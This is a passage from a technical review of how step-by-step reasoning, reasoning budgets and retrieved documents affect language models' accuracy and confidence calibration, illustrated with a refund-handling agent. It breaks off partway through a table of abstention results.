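Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) got a much less favourable result with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They ran four open-weight models with and without a step-by-step prompt on mathematics problems with figures (MathVista), expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro), questions about photographs that require outside knowledge (OK-VQA), and identification of cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pets). They also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained as a reasoning model.

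For each answer, they recorded the token probability, the agreement among ten samples, and a self-report. For the self-report, the model said whether it was confident in its answer, and the score was the probability of "yes" as against "no". To compare these measures, they used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which shows how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers first. A perfect ranking of the answers scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Qwen3-VL-8B had these results on MathVista:

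| | No reasoning | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| PRR of token probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| PRR of self-report | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| PRR of agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Accuracy rose by 17 points, but token probability, which had been a useful guide to whether an answer was correct, became useless. Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, the model gives a length as 3 inches when the right answer is 2. Suppose that before any reasoning its probabilities are 60% for "3 inches" and 40% for "2 inches". While reasoning, the model misreads the picture, writes down a wrong measurement and builds on it in the following steps. By the end, the probability of "3 inches" is close to 100% because any other answer would contradict what the model has written.

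"2 inches" would have been just as probable if the model had read the picture correctly. Once the model has reasoned, the token probability measures how well the answer follows from that reasoning. An agent instead needs what *CALIBER* (2026) describes as the probability that a solution reached through several steps of reasoning is correct.

A basic rule of probability shows where the original uncertainty has gone:

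P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

The sum runs over all the chains of thought the model might write. Suppose 60% of them lead to "3 inches" and 40% to "2 inches", and each makes its own conclusion almost certain. The last factor is then always close to 0 or 1, so a single run shows nearly 100% confidence in whichever answer it reaches. Only repeated runs reveal the 60%, because about six in ten of them end with "3 inches". Agreement between runs can therefore remain informative when token probability no longer is.

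Several results support this account. Welch and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer at successive points in the reasoning, and found that it rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. The probability was also higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length can't explain the increase.

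To test the effect of these mentions directly, they then masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning on 3,900 OK-VQA questions and measured the probability of the same answer again. The PRR of this probability had been 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, the PRR was 0.522 without reasoning and 0.115 with it, and masking the answer raised it only to 0.200. Much of the effect remains there because a calculation can make its result obvious without stating it.

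*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same problem in text models and proposes computing confidence from the reasoning tokens and ignoring the answer.

### How much of the conflict comes from the measure

Yoon and colleagues used verbalized confidence and text, whereas Welch and colleagues got their bad results with token probability and images. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, help separate the effect of the confidence measure from that of the input type because they measured token probability in text. They tested seven chat models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, with and without a step-by-step prompt. Reasoning raised ECE in five of the seven. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.11 to 0.28, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.13 to 0.11.

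They also analysed separately the questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these can't change, so any change in ECE comes from confidence. ECE rose in all seven models, including GPT-4o (from 0.07 to 0.09), so GPT-4o's overall improvement came from the questions where reasoning had changed its answer. The way reasoning inflates token probability therefore doesn't depend on images.

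Welch and colleagues provide the best evidence on the choice of measure, because they applied three measures to the same models and questions. They tested four models on four datasets with and without a step-by-step prompt, giving 16 comparisons. Reasoning improved the ECE of token probability in only 3 of them, of self-report in 10, and of agreement in all 16. A study that recorded only token probability would therefore have concluded that reasoning harms calibration, the opposite of the conclusion from agreement alone.

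The measure doesn't explain everything. Self-report became worse calibrated in six cases, all four on OK-VQA and two on Oxford Pets. In five of the six, the model's accuracy also fell, which looks like the hard-easy effect. Self-report improved every time on the mathematics and exam questions. On Oxford Pets, where reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B less accurate, the PRR of agreement also fell, from 0.525 to 0.264.

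The results for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B are less favourable, because its self-reports ranked answers less well than the chat version's did on all four datasets. The same conditioning may be happening a second time, since a reasoning model also reasons before it says whether it is confident. Once that reasoning leans towards "yes", the probability of the word "yes" is high. Asking for a number or a label avoids reading confidence from a token probability, but the stated confidence can be inflated too. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that it may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was.

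### Differences between tasks and models

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, measured verbalized confidence, as Yoon and colleagues did, and tested one of the same pairs of models, but found that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. On competition mathematics, ECE was 0.752 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.240 for the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The reasoning model's ECE was also lower on graduate-level science questions (0.217 against 0.411). But it was higher on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (0.702 against 0.623), and on FreshQA, which asks about facts that may have changed recently.

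R1-Distill-Qwen was trained to reason by imitating a stronger model's output. Skywork-32B, which is R1-Distill-Qwen with added reinforcement learning, had a lower ECE on all these tests, but on the two factual tests the improvement only brought ECE back to about the chat model's level. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on factual questions too (0.324 against 0.515 on SimpleQA), although it also answered more of the questions correctly.

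The reasoning model did poorly on facts partly because it refused fewer questions. Over the two factual tests, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered and R1-Distill-Qwen only 76. ECE covers only the questions that a model attempts, so the reasoning model was also scored on many questions that the chat model had avoided, and it answered under 4% of those correctly. On the questions that both attempted, they were equally accurate, at about 17%, but the reasoning model still had the higher ECE (0.640 against 0.591). An agent that relies on the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly could get worse after a switch to such a reasoning model, even if average accuracy doesn't change.

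The studies also disagree partly because they asked for confidence in different ways. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues used ten labels in their main experiments. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number instead, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, hardly better than the chat model's 0.195. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model had the higher ECE in three of four pairs. But the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in every pair on both datasets. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen reached 0.806 and Qwen2.5-Instruct 0.735. With bare numbers, reasoning therefore improved the ranking of answers more dependably than the level of confidence. Better ranking is still useful, because a fitted formula can correct the level afterwards.

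Whether reasoning improves calibration also depends on how difficult the questions are. On TriviaQA, where R1-Distill-Qwen got 73% of answers right, its ECE with numerical confidence was slightly better than the chat model's. The two were about equal on NonambigQA, where it got about half right, and its ECE was clearly worse on SimpleQA, where it got 7% right. More reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, but it can produce an argument for a guess. Fu and colleagues saw something similar in subjects that need little reasoning, such as history. Reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

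Models trained by different companies may also differ. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked vision-language models questions about videos that didn't contain the answers. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of correct abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points, but reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning barely changed its calibration. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than earlier models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Some of that improvement may have come from other changes in training.

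### Choosing the mode and the measure together

A developer who can read token probabilities has a good reason to let the model answer simple questions directly. Welch and colleagues found that token probability had the lowest ECE of the three measures in 13 of 16 cases without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 with reasoning. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) also found that token probability separated right from wrong answers better than verbalized confidence did in four models without reasoning. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability and 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence labels.

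The same study suggests caution about verbalized confidence in any mode. Each model first answered and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and this also held for four reasoning models. High stated confidence may therefore mainly indicate that the model is willing to give its answer to a user. Still, verbalized confidence and token probability seem to draw on different information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal state just after its answer explained a large part of its verbalized confidence that six measures of token probability could not.

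For tasks that need several steps of thought, reasoning is usually the better choice because it improves accuracy, and an exploratory reasoning model is better than a step-by-step prompt. The developer should then ignore the token probability of the answer. Asking the model to choose from ten labelled levels of confidence takes little compute, while measuring agreement between repeated samples is more robust but takes much more. On MathVista, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 1,400 tokens per answer, so ten samples take about 14,000, whereas one answer with a step-by-step prompt took about 170. An agent could save money by sampling repeatedly only before actions that would be hard to undo.

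For leading models that don't return token probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra, only verbalized confidence and agreement are available. Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size, so evidence from these smaller models may understate what larger models gain.

The refund shop could test whether its own agent should reason first by running past requests with and without reasoning. It should measure confidence by token probability, if available, for direct answers and by labels or agreement for reasoned ones, because using token probability for both would put reasoning at a disadvantage. It should then set a threshold for each mode on half of the requests and count the points each earns on the other half. The shop should also separately score requests that depend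 on a single fact, such as whether a product has a two-year guarantee, because reasoning may make the model confident in a guess on those.

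## How much reasoning to allow, and when to ask for the confidence

A developer who lets a model reason must also decide how much. The reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may write before it must answer, and developers set it as a number of tokens or as an effort level such as low, medium or high. Some studies find that a larger budget improves calibration and others find that it worsens it, but they measured very different things, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest.

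### Where more reasoning helped

*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 competition mathematics problems, with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model started to finish before the limit, the researchers added "Wait" to keep it going, and at the limit they made it answer. They accepted an answer only if its token probability was above a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95, and otherwise counted the model as declining to answer.

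With a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every problem and got more right as the reasoning budget grew. With a threshold of 0.95, they answered few problems at small budgets, but with very high accuracy. At larger budgets they answered more, sometimes with lower accuracy, but answering more can still raise the total score. If each mistake loses a point, a model that answers 5 problems and gets them all right scores 5, while one that answers 15 and gets 13 right scores 11. When Jurayj and colleagues used this penalty, both models scored much better with the 0.95 threshold than when they answered everything. With that threshold, R1 also scored well above s1 at large budgets, although the two were about equal when mistakes weren't penalised.

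Token probability worked surprisingly well here, given how badly reasoning damaged it in Welch and colleagues' experiments. The cut-off probably explains the difference. A model that has to answer halfway through a calculation has no result to copy, so it doesn't give any answer a high probability. Its token probability then mostly shows whether it has finished, and on hard mathematics a finished answer is more likely to be correct. The result may not carry over to tasks where the model always reaches some conclusion. With 30 problems and no ECE, the study supports a larger reasoning budget for a model that can decline to answer, but it doesn't establish that the model's confidence is calibrated.

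Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, tested whether models could find every solution to problems that have many. The two tasks were to list every timetable without clashes and to list every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. After answering, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this with recall, the share of all solutions that it had found. An agent faces the same kind of task when it must find every order affected by a faulty batch.

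On the timetables, models with short chains of thought had an ECE above 78 points. Long chains lowered it by at least 18 points in each of three model families. The ECE of OpenAI's o4-mini fell to single digits, but that of the open models stayed above 56 points. In two of the families, the short and long chains came from different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so chain length wasn't the only difference.

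A further experiment gives better evidence about the reasoning budget itself. Guan and colleagues interrupted the long reasoning at set points and collected the answer so far. Recall rose and confidence fell with more rounds of reflection. They also found that confidence was lower on problems with longer chains of reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because the difficulty of the problem may cause both.

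The very high ECE values may partly result from how the question was worded. The prompt asked for confidence "in the proposed answer", which a model could take to mean confidence that the listed solutions are correct, even if others are missing. On the subset task, Qwen3-8B with long chains had a recall of 21% and an ECE of 68 points, which implies an average confidence of about 90% if nearly all its ratings were too high. That is close to its accuracy on the solutions it listed, 86% of which were correct. On the timetables, though, only 55% were correct, so the model was overconfident whichever way it interpreted the question. A developer who cares about completeness should ask for the probability that nothing is missing.

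### Where more reasoning seemed to hurt

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took 300 sentences from the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, which labels many of its findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and had models predict them. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 41.7% correctly. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On a scale from 0 for low to 3 for very high, its average label also rose from 6% above the experts' average without reasoning to 21% above it at 384 tokens.

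This is overconfidence in the science, which is different from a model's overconfidence in its own answers. A model that predicts "high" where the experts wrote "medium" has overestimated how settled a finding is. It might also have given its label a 40% chance of being right, which would be well calibrated, but the researchers didn't ask for its confidence. The study therefore can't show how reasoning affects calibration in the sense that matters for the refund agent. It does show that more reasoning can make one model's judgements of evidence worse, though the early gain of 3.3 points amounts to only ten sentences and the later fall to 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate (48.7%) of the models prompted without search or further training. This stronger reasoning model also had a much smaller upward bias than the chat model GPT-4o.

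When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. They conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning. But their test sentences came word for word from public IPCC reports, which print the correct label directly after each sentence. A search for the sentence could therefore return the label, and they describe no filter to prevent this. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a similar 88.3%, as one would expect if both models were mostly copying. Repeating the test with the IPCC reports blocked would show whether copying explains the gain.

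Search helped much less when models could not copy the answer from a published source. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked for population statistics that they had computed from raw data and that were not published in that form. In a small experiment, estimates made with search were better than those made without it in only 39.8% of comparisons, and the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 140%.

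In their main experiment, nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, estimated 400 statistics at varying levels of effort. For each estimate, they also gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Depending on the model and effort level, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher effort made the ranges wider, but it had no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often the ranges contained the true value. By contrast, *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that higher effort generally improved both the calibration and the precision of ranges when models forecast quantities from background material. The results may differ because a model can reason about background material, but more reasoning can't recover a health statistic it never learned.

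*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast within a single study, which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three reasoning levels on five sets of questions. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. Averaged over all five sets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the abstract states that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

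The evidence for that statement comes partly from questions that a model got wrong at every level. On these, confidence rose by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Such a rise is a hazard for an agent, but it can also happen when calibration is perfect. Suppose extra reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the model raises its confidence on every question from 60% to 80%. It is calibrated both times, yet its confidence on the remaining errors rises by 20 points. A better test is whether confidence rises less on wrong answers than on right ones.

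*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* argues that calibration first improves with the budget and then gets worse. Its experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trap questions, which invite a particular mistake, and used four prompts that asked for increasing amounts of reasoning. Adding its figures for overconfidence to those for accuracy gives the mean confidence:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
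|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The reported ECE can't be right, because ECE can never be smaller than overconfidence, in which opposite errors cancel out. Without reasoning, ECE should be at least 0.493. The other columns show that the model was almost certain at every reasoning budget and that reasoning made it more accurate, so it was most overconfident without reasoning.

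Even these figures are uncertain, because only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and a model may be more likely to leave out its confidence when it is unsure. The larger Llama-3.3-70B ran only without reasoning, so its result doesn't show how the reasoning budget affects calibration.

### Commitment to an early answer

The paper's proposed mechanism, hypothesis lock-in, is more useful than its data. One of the paper's trap questions shows how lock-in would work. A frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. How many days does it need to reach the top? The tempting answer is 10, because the frog gains one metre a day. Once a model has written this, text that supports 10 becomes more likely than text that questions it. By the time the model has to state its confidence, its context contains a long, consistent argument for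 10. If the model never drops its first answer, more reasoning raises its confidence without changing its chance of being right.

The mechanism should fail when the model actually revises its first answer. A model that tracks the frog's height will calculate that it is at 7 metres after seven nights and reaches the top on day 8, which contradicts the first answer. The paper acknowledges that models can do this, and the rise in accuracy from 46% to 74% suggests that Llama often did. Lock-in should therefore be worst when an answer is tempting and reasoning cannot check it, as with an obscure date. It should matter less in mathematics, where a calculation can expose a mistake. The results of Mei and colleagues fit this pattern, as does the fall in confidence when Guan and colleagues gave models more rounds of reflection.

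If lock-in is the cause, the length of the reasoning should matter less than what happens in it. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between length and confidence. The estimated effect was close to zero in most models, and its direction varied. Yoon and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from making models keep reasoning after they had finished.

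*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes premature confidence, where a model is confident from the start of its reasoning, from confidence that builds up as it reasons. In Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, premature confidence on chemistry questions increased with size, even before any reinforcement learning. Kumaran found another sign of commitment in a model's internal state right after it answered. That state already reflected whether the model would later stand by its answer, although it had not yet seen the prompt offering the choice.

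A developer can check for lock-in by interrupting the reasoning at several points and recording the answer and confidence each time. If wrong answers are usually present at the first interruption and the model's confidence in them keeps rising, a larger reasoning budget is mostly increasing confidence without improving accuracy. The larger budget is useful if the model often replaces wrong answers with right ones as it reasons.

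### Confidence before reasoning and after it

The meaning of a model's confidence can also change during reasoning. Before the model starts, confidence is the estimated chance that it will solve the problem, averaged over all the ways its reasoning might go, or P(right | question). Afterwards, it is the estimated chance that this particular answer is right, or P(right | question, reasoning, answer). The same distinction applies to an agent that estimates its chance of success before a task and again at the end.

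A model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence after reasoning can differ widely on a single question. But if both are calibrated, their averages over many questions must be equal, because both must equal the model's accuracy. If average confidence is 70% before reasoning and 85% after it, at least one of them is miscalibrated. A developer can compare the averages without knowing any of the right answers.

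*CALIBER*, a training method from Cohere Labs, has a model state its confidence before and after reasoning, with a different target for each. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target for the confidence before reasoning is 24/32, or 75%, on every attempt. The target for the confidence after reasoning is 100% on the 24 correct attempts and 0% on the 8 wrong ones. Each confidence c with target t earns a reward of 1 − (c − t)². A correct answer earns a separate reward, since otherwise the model could do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

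In one example, the trained model had to work out how many people each flu patient infects if 196 people are ill after two rounds. It started at 80% confidence. Its equation gave about 13.5, but the question asked for a whole number, so it answered 14, which was wrong, and lowered its confidence to 30%.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and scored only the confidence given after reasoning. On new mathematics problems, the smaller model's ECE was 0.028, against 0.059 for the best method that used a single confidence. The larger model's ECE was 0.022, only slightly lower than the best competing method's 0.023, but that method's confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC was 0.51, against 0.80 for the researchers' method). Ordinary training for correct answers alone gave an ECE of 0.211 for the smaller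 model and 0.162 for the larger one.

The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model's ECE was 0.025, against 0.090 for the next best method. On SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% right, ECE remained high, at 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one. Training on mathematics therefore did not lower the models' confidence enough on factual questions they could not answer.

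The researchers also swapped the targets to test whether matching them matters. On mathematics, the smaller model had a slightly lower ECE with swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028). On the three other sets of questions, both models had a lower ECE with matched targets. For the larger model, some of the difference may come from the training schedule, because the swapped version spent 400 of its 500 steps in the first stage and the matched version only 100.

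The confidence a model gives before reasoning is not yet dependable. In the larger model, it averaged 93.6% on mathematics problems the model later solved and 91.2% on those it got wrong. On SimpleQA, the averages were 87.8% and 87.6%. The smaller model did better on mathematics, averaging 78.5% on problems it solved and 62.6% on those it got wrong. If confidence before reasoning were dependable, the refund agent could use it to decide which requests to pass straight to a person, without using a large reasoning budget on them. To decide whether to carry out a refund, the agent should use the confidence after reasoning, which in the larger model averaged 86.8% for right mathematics answers and 64.6% for wrong ones.

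A developer who can't train the model can instead ask for confidence a third time, in a new session that includes the finished reasoning. Mei and colleagues tried this with three prompts. A neutral request slightly raised the average ECE, while asking the model to find flaws lowered it, especially on SimpleQA. In one case, the model had used guesses about two artists' careers to arrive at 1961 with 75% confidence, when the correct year was 1969. On review, it noted that the reasoning rested on guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%. But the method made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, so developers should test it on the model they plan to use.

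### Choosing a budget

No single budget is best for every model and task, so the refund shop should measure several. It can run the same past requests at each effort level and plot accuracy, ECE and AUROC against the average number of tokens used. These invented results show how to read the curves:

| Tokens | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 88% | 0.10 | 0.68 |
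| 500 | 86% | 91% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 97% | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 8,000 | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.66 |

ECE is lowest at 500 tokens, but 2,000 is probably the better choice because accuracy is 4 points higher and AUROC is no worse. A fitted formula can correct the excess confidence. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy has stopped rising and AUROC has dropped, and the formula can't correct the drop in AUROC.

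The shop must also count the requests that get no usable answer. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model returned nothing usable for 88.8% of questions at a budget of 2,000 tokens, because it used the whole budget on reasoning. Its median error on the rest was only 5.9%, compared with 24.2% at high effort, but the questions it answered were probably easier. Comparing budgets only on requests answered at every budget removes this bias, and the shop should count missing answers as requests passed to a person.

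Averages can also hide losses on individual requests. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models as agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Every model failed at its highest effort on some tasks it solved at its lowest. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since a model can solve a task once and then fail it at the same effort. The shop should therefore run each request several times at each budget and check whether results differ more between budgets than between runs at the same budget.

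The final choice of budget uses the same method as the choice between answering directly and reasoning first. Thresholds are set on half of the requests, points are counted on the other half, and single-fact requests are scored separately. The best budget for each group gives the most points after subtracting the cost of the tokens.

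## What extra information does to accuracy and confidence

A document can supply a fact that a model never learned. The refund agent didn't learn in training whether a certain kettle has a two-year guarantee, so a program finds the warranty terms and adds them to the prompt. The program may also find last year's terms, the terms for a different kettle or a page about delivery times, and the agent's confidence should depend on which of these the prompt contains.

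### Four kinds of passage

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, sort retrieved passages into four kinds. Supporting passages back the right answer, contradicting passages back a wrong one, insufficient passages are on topic but don't settle the question, and irrelevant passages are unrelated to it.

Irrelevant passages would not change an ideal judge's answer or confidence. An insufficient passage should change them little, though it may rule out some answers. Supporting and contradicting passages are harder to handle because both state an answer and the judge can't tell which is right, so it has to weigh them by how reliable they are.

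Bayes' rule gives how much weight each piece of evidence should get. Suppose the agent starts out 60% confident that the kettle has a two-year guarantee, odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. It then reads a page that says so, from a source that is right 90% of the time. This multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving 13.5, or 93% confidence. If a second, independent page of the same quality says the opposite, the odds return to 1.5 and confidence to 60%. But if the second page comes from a source that is right only 60% of the time, it divides the odds by just 1.5, and confidence falls only to 90%. A copy of the first page should change nothing, because it adds no independent evidence.

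### Retrieval from Wikipedia

Liu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the reasoning models R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The questions came from Natural Questions, which contains real search queries; HotpotQA and Bamboogle, which require combining several facts; and StrategyQA, which contains yes/no questions. Each model read three Wikipedia passages, chosen by either a keyword search or a neural network, and gave an answer with a percentage confidence.

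Averaged over the datasets, ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. It varied widely between datasets, from 0.17–0.27 on StrategyQA to 0.57–0.76 on Bamboogle.

These are very poor scores, but the models did even worse without retrieval. With the same plain prompt, Llama's average ECE was 0.538 without passages and 0.455 with keyword search. The other three models improved too, with either search method. Some of the improvement is probably the hard-easy effect, but AUROC rose in seven of the eight comparisons, so discrimination mostly improved too. Liu and colleagues suggest that reading about the people and places in a question helps a model detect gaps in its knowledge. They also cite earlier work in which retrieval raised the ECE of most other confidence measures, so the benefit may be specific to verbalized confidence.

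### What contradiction and noise do

To find out which passages cause the trouble, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write contradicting, insufficient and irrelevant passages for each question. A model read the supporting passage either alone or together with two passages of one other kind. These are the results for two models, averaged over the four datasets and over the three possible positions of the supporting passage:

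| Passages | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | R1-Distill-Llama: ECE | R1-Distill-Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two insufficient passages | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two contradicting passages | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

A supporting passage on its own clearly improves calibration, with Llama's ECE at 0.093 compared with 0.538 without any passages. Contradiction worsened calibration by far the most. The paper reports that it raised ECE by 31.6 percentage points on Natural Questions and 35.1 on Bamboogle (written as "%" in the paper), which roughly quadrupled it.

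A drop in accuracy is unavoidable here. If three equally credible passages name three different answers, a judge with no other knowledge will be right a third of the time. It should give about 33% confidence, but the models' average confidence stayed close to its level with the supporting passage alone. On StrategyQA, AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. StrategyQA questions are yes/no, so both contradicting passages backed the same wrong answer, and the models were probably most confident when they followed this majority.

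Irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence, although they contained no evidence. One such passage, paired with a question about the Paris Agreement, describes how to make sourdough bread. ECE worsened clearly for Llama and slightly for R1-Distill-Llama. When Llama read only irrelevant passages, its AUROC was 0.738, the highest in any of these conditions. Its confidence apparently still reflected which questions it could answer from memory.

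### Training a model to judge its passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules. If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them. If some passages are irrelevant, it should ignore them. If no passage helps, it should again answer from memory.

To teach these rules, the researchers gave each model HotpotQA questions with different mixtures of passages and collected 16 responses per question. In each response, the model classified every passage, judged whether the passages agreed, and then gave an answer and a confidence. A program discarded responses that misclassified passages or didn't apply the rules, then kept the response with the best Brier score for each question. This reduced 96,000 responses per model to 1,945, and the researchers then trained each model on its own selected responses.

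Training lowered the average ECE from 0.405 to 0.296 in tests with artificial noise, and from 0.49 to 0.30 with passages that the neural network had retrieved. The paper reports these reductions as 10.9% and 39.0%, but the first figure is in percentage points and the second is relative. In percentage points, the reductions are about 11 and 19. Accuracy rose by one or two points in three models and fell by about five in Llama.

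Developers who can't train a model can put the rules in the prompt. This lowered average ECE to 0.350, half the reduction from training, although average AUROC fell slightly. Training only on the selected answers and confidence levels, without the written judgements of the passages, brought no average gain. The gain therefore seems to come from judging the passages first, which developers can ask for in a prompt.

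### Should a model in doubt rely on memory?

The rule for contradictions is the most questionable of the three. The paper's example asks which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. One passage correctly gives Rigel VII, and the other two give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the conflict and answered "Xenon Prime" from memory with 10% confidence. For a wrong answer, 10% is a much better confidence than 80%, but the model had rejected all three candidates, including the correct one, and chosen a planet that no passage mentioned.

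In the kettle example, the two pages were equally reliable and cancelled out exactly, so under Bayes' rule the agent was correct to fall back on memory and stay at its original 60%. If one page is more reliable, ignoring both discards evidence. Falling back on memory can also be wrong when the question is open-ended, because even evenly matched passages make it likely that the answer is one of those they name.

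Liu and colleagues accept that a contradicted passage may be right and that the model's memory may be out of date. They defend the rule as a cautious choice when a model can't tell which source is right, and the accuracy figures give some support for this. For the refund agent, though, memory is the worst source available, since the model never learned the shop's current terms. The agent should compare the dates and origins of the documents, keep the best-supported answer and lower its confidence, so that the case falls below the 90% threshold and goes to a person.

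### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Earlier research focused on whether the documents contain enough information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer. Sufficiency can therefore be judged without knowing the right answer, but a document with a wrong answer can also count as sufficient.

The models declined fewer questions once they had documents. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions. But all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the documents did not contain enough information to answer.

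The leading models of the time correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context, sometimes because they could supply the missing information themselves and sometimes because yes/no questions are easy to guess. Declining all such questions would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when to answer by combining a second model's judgement of whether the context was sufficient with the first model's stated confidence. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10%.

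Checking whether a document has enough information to answer a question can't detect one that is clear and complete but wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared the effects of missing and misleading evidence on three small models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test missing evidence, it gave the models five passages on related topics that didn't contain the answer. To test misleading evidence, it used a program to replace the answer in a supporting passage with another of the same type, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and added four passages that didn't contain an answer.

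When the prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered about 1% or fewer of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. Setiawan also tried other instructions and checks:

| Instruction or check | Questions answered with misleading evidence | Questions answered with supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
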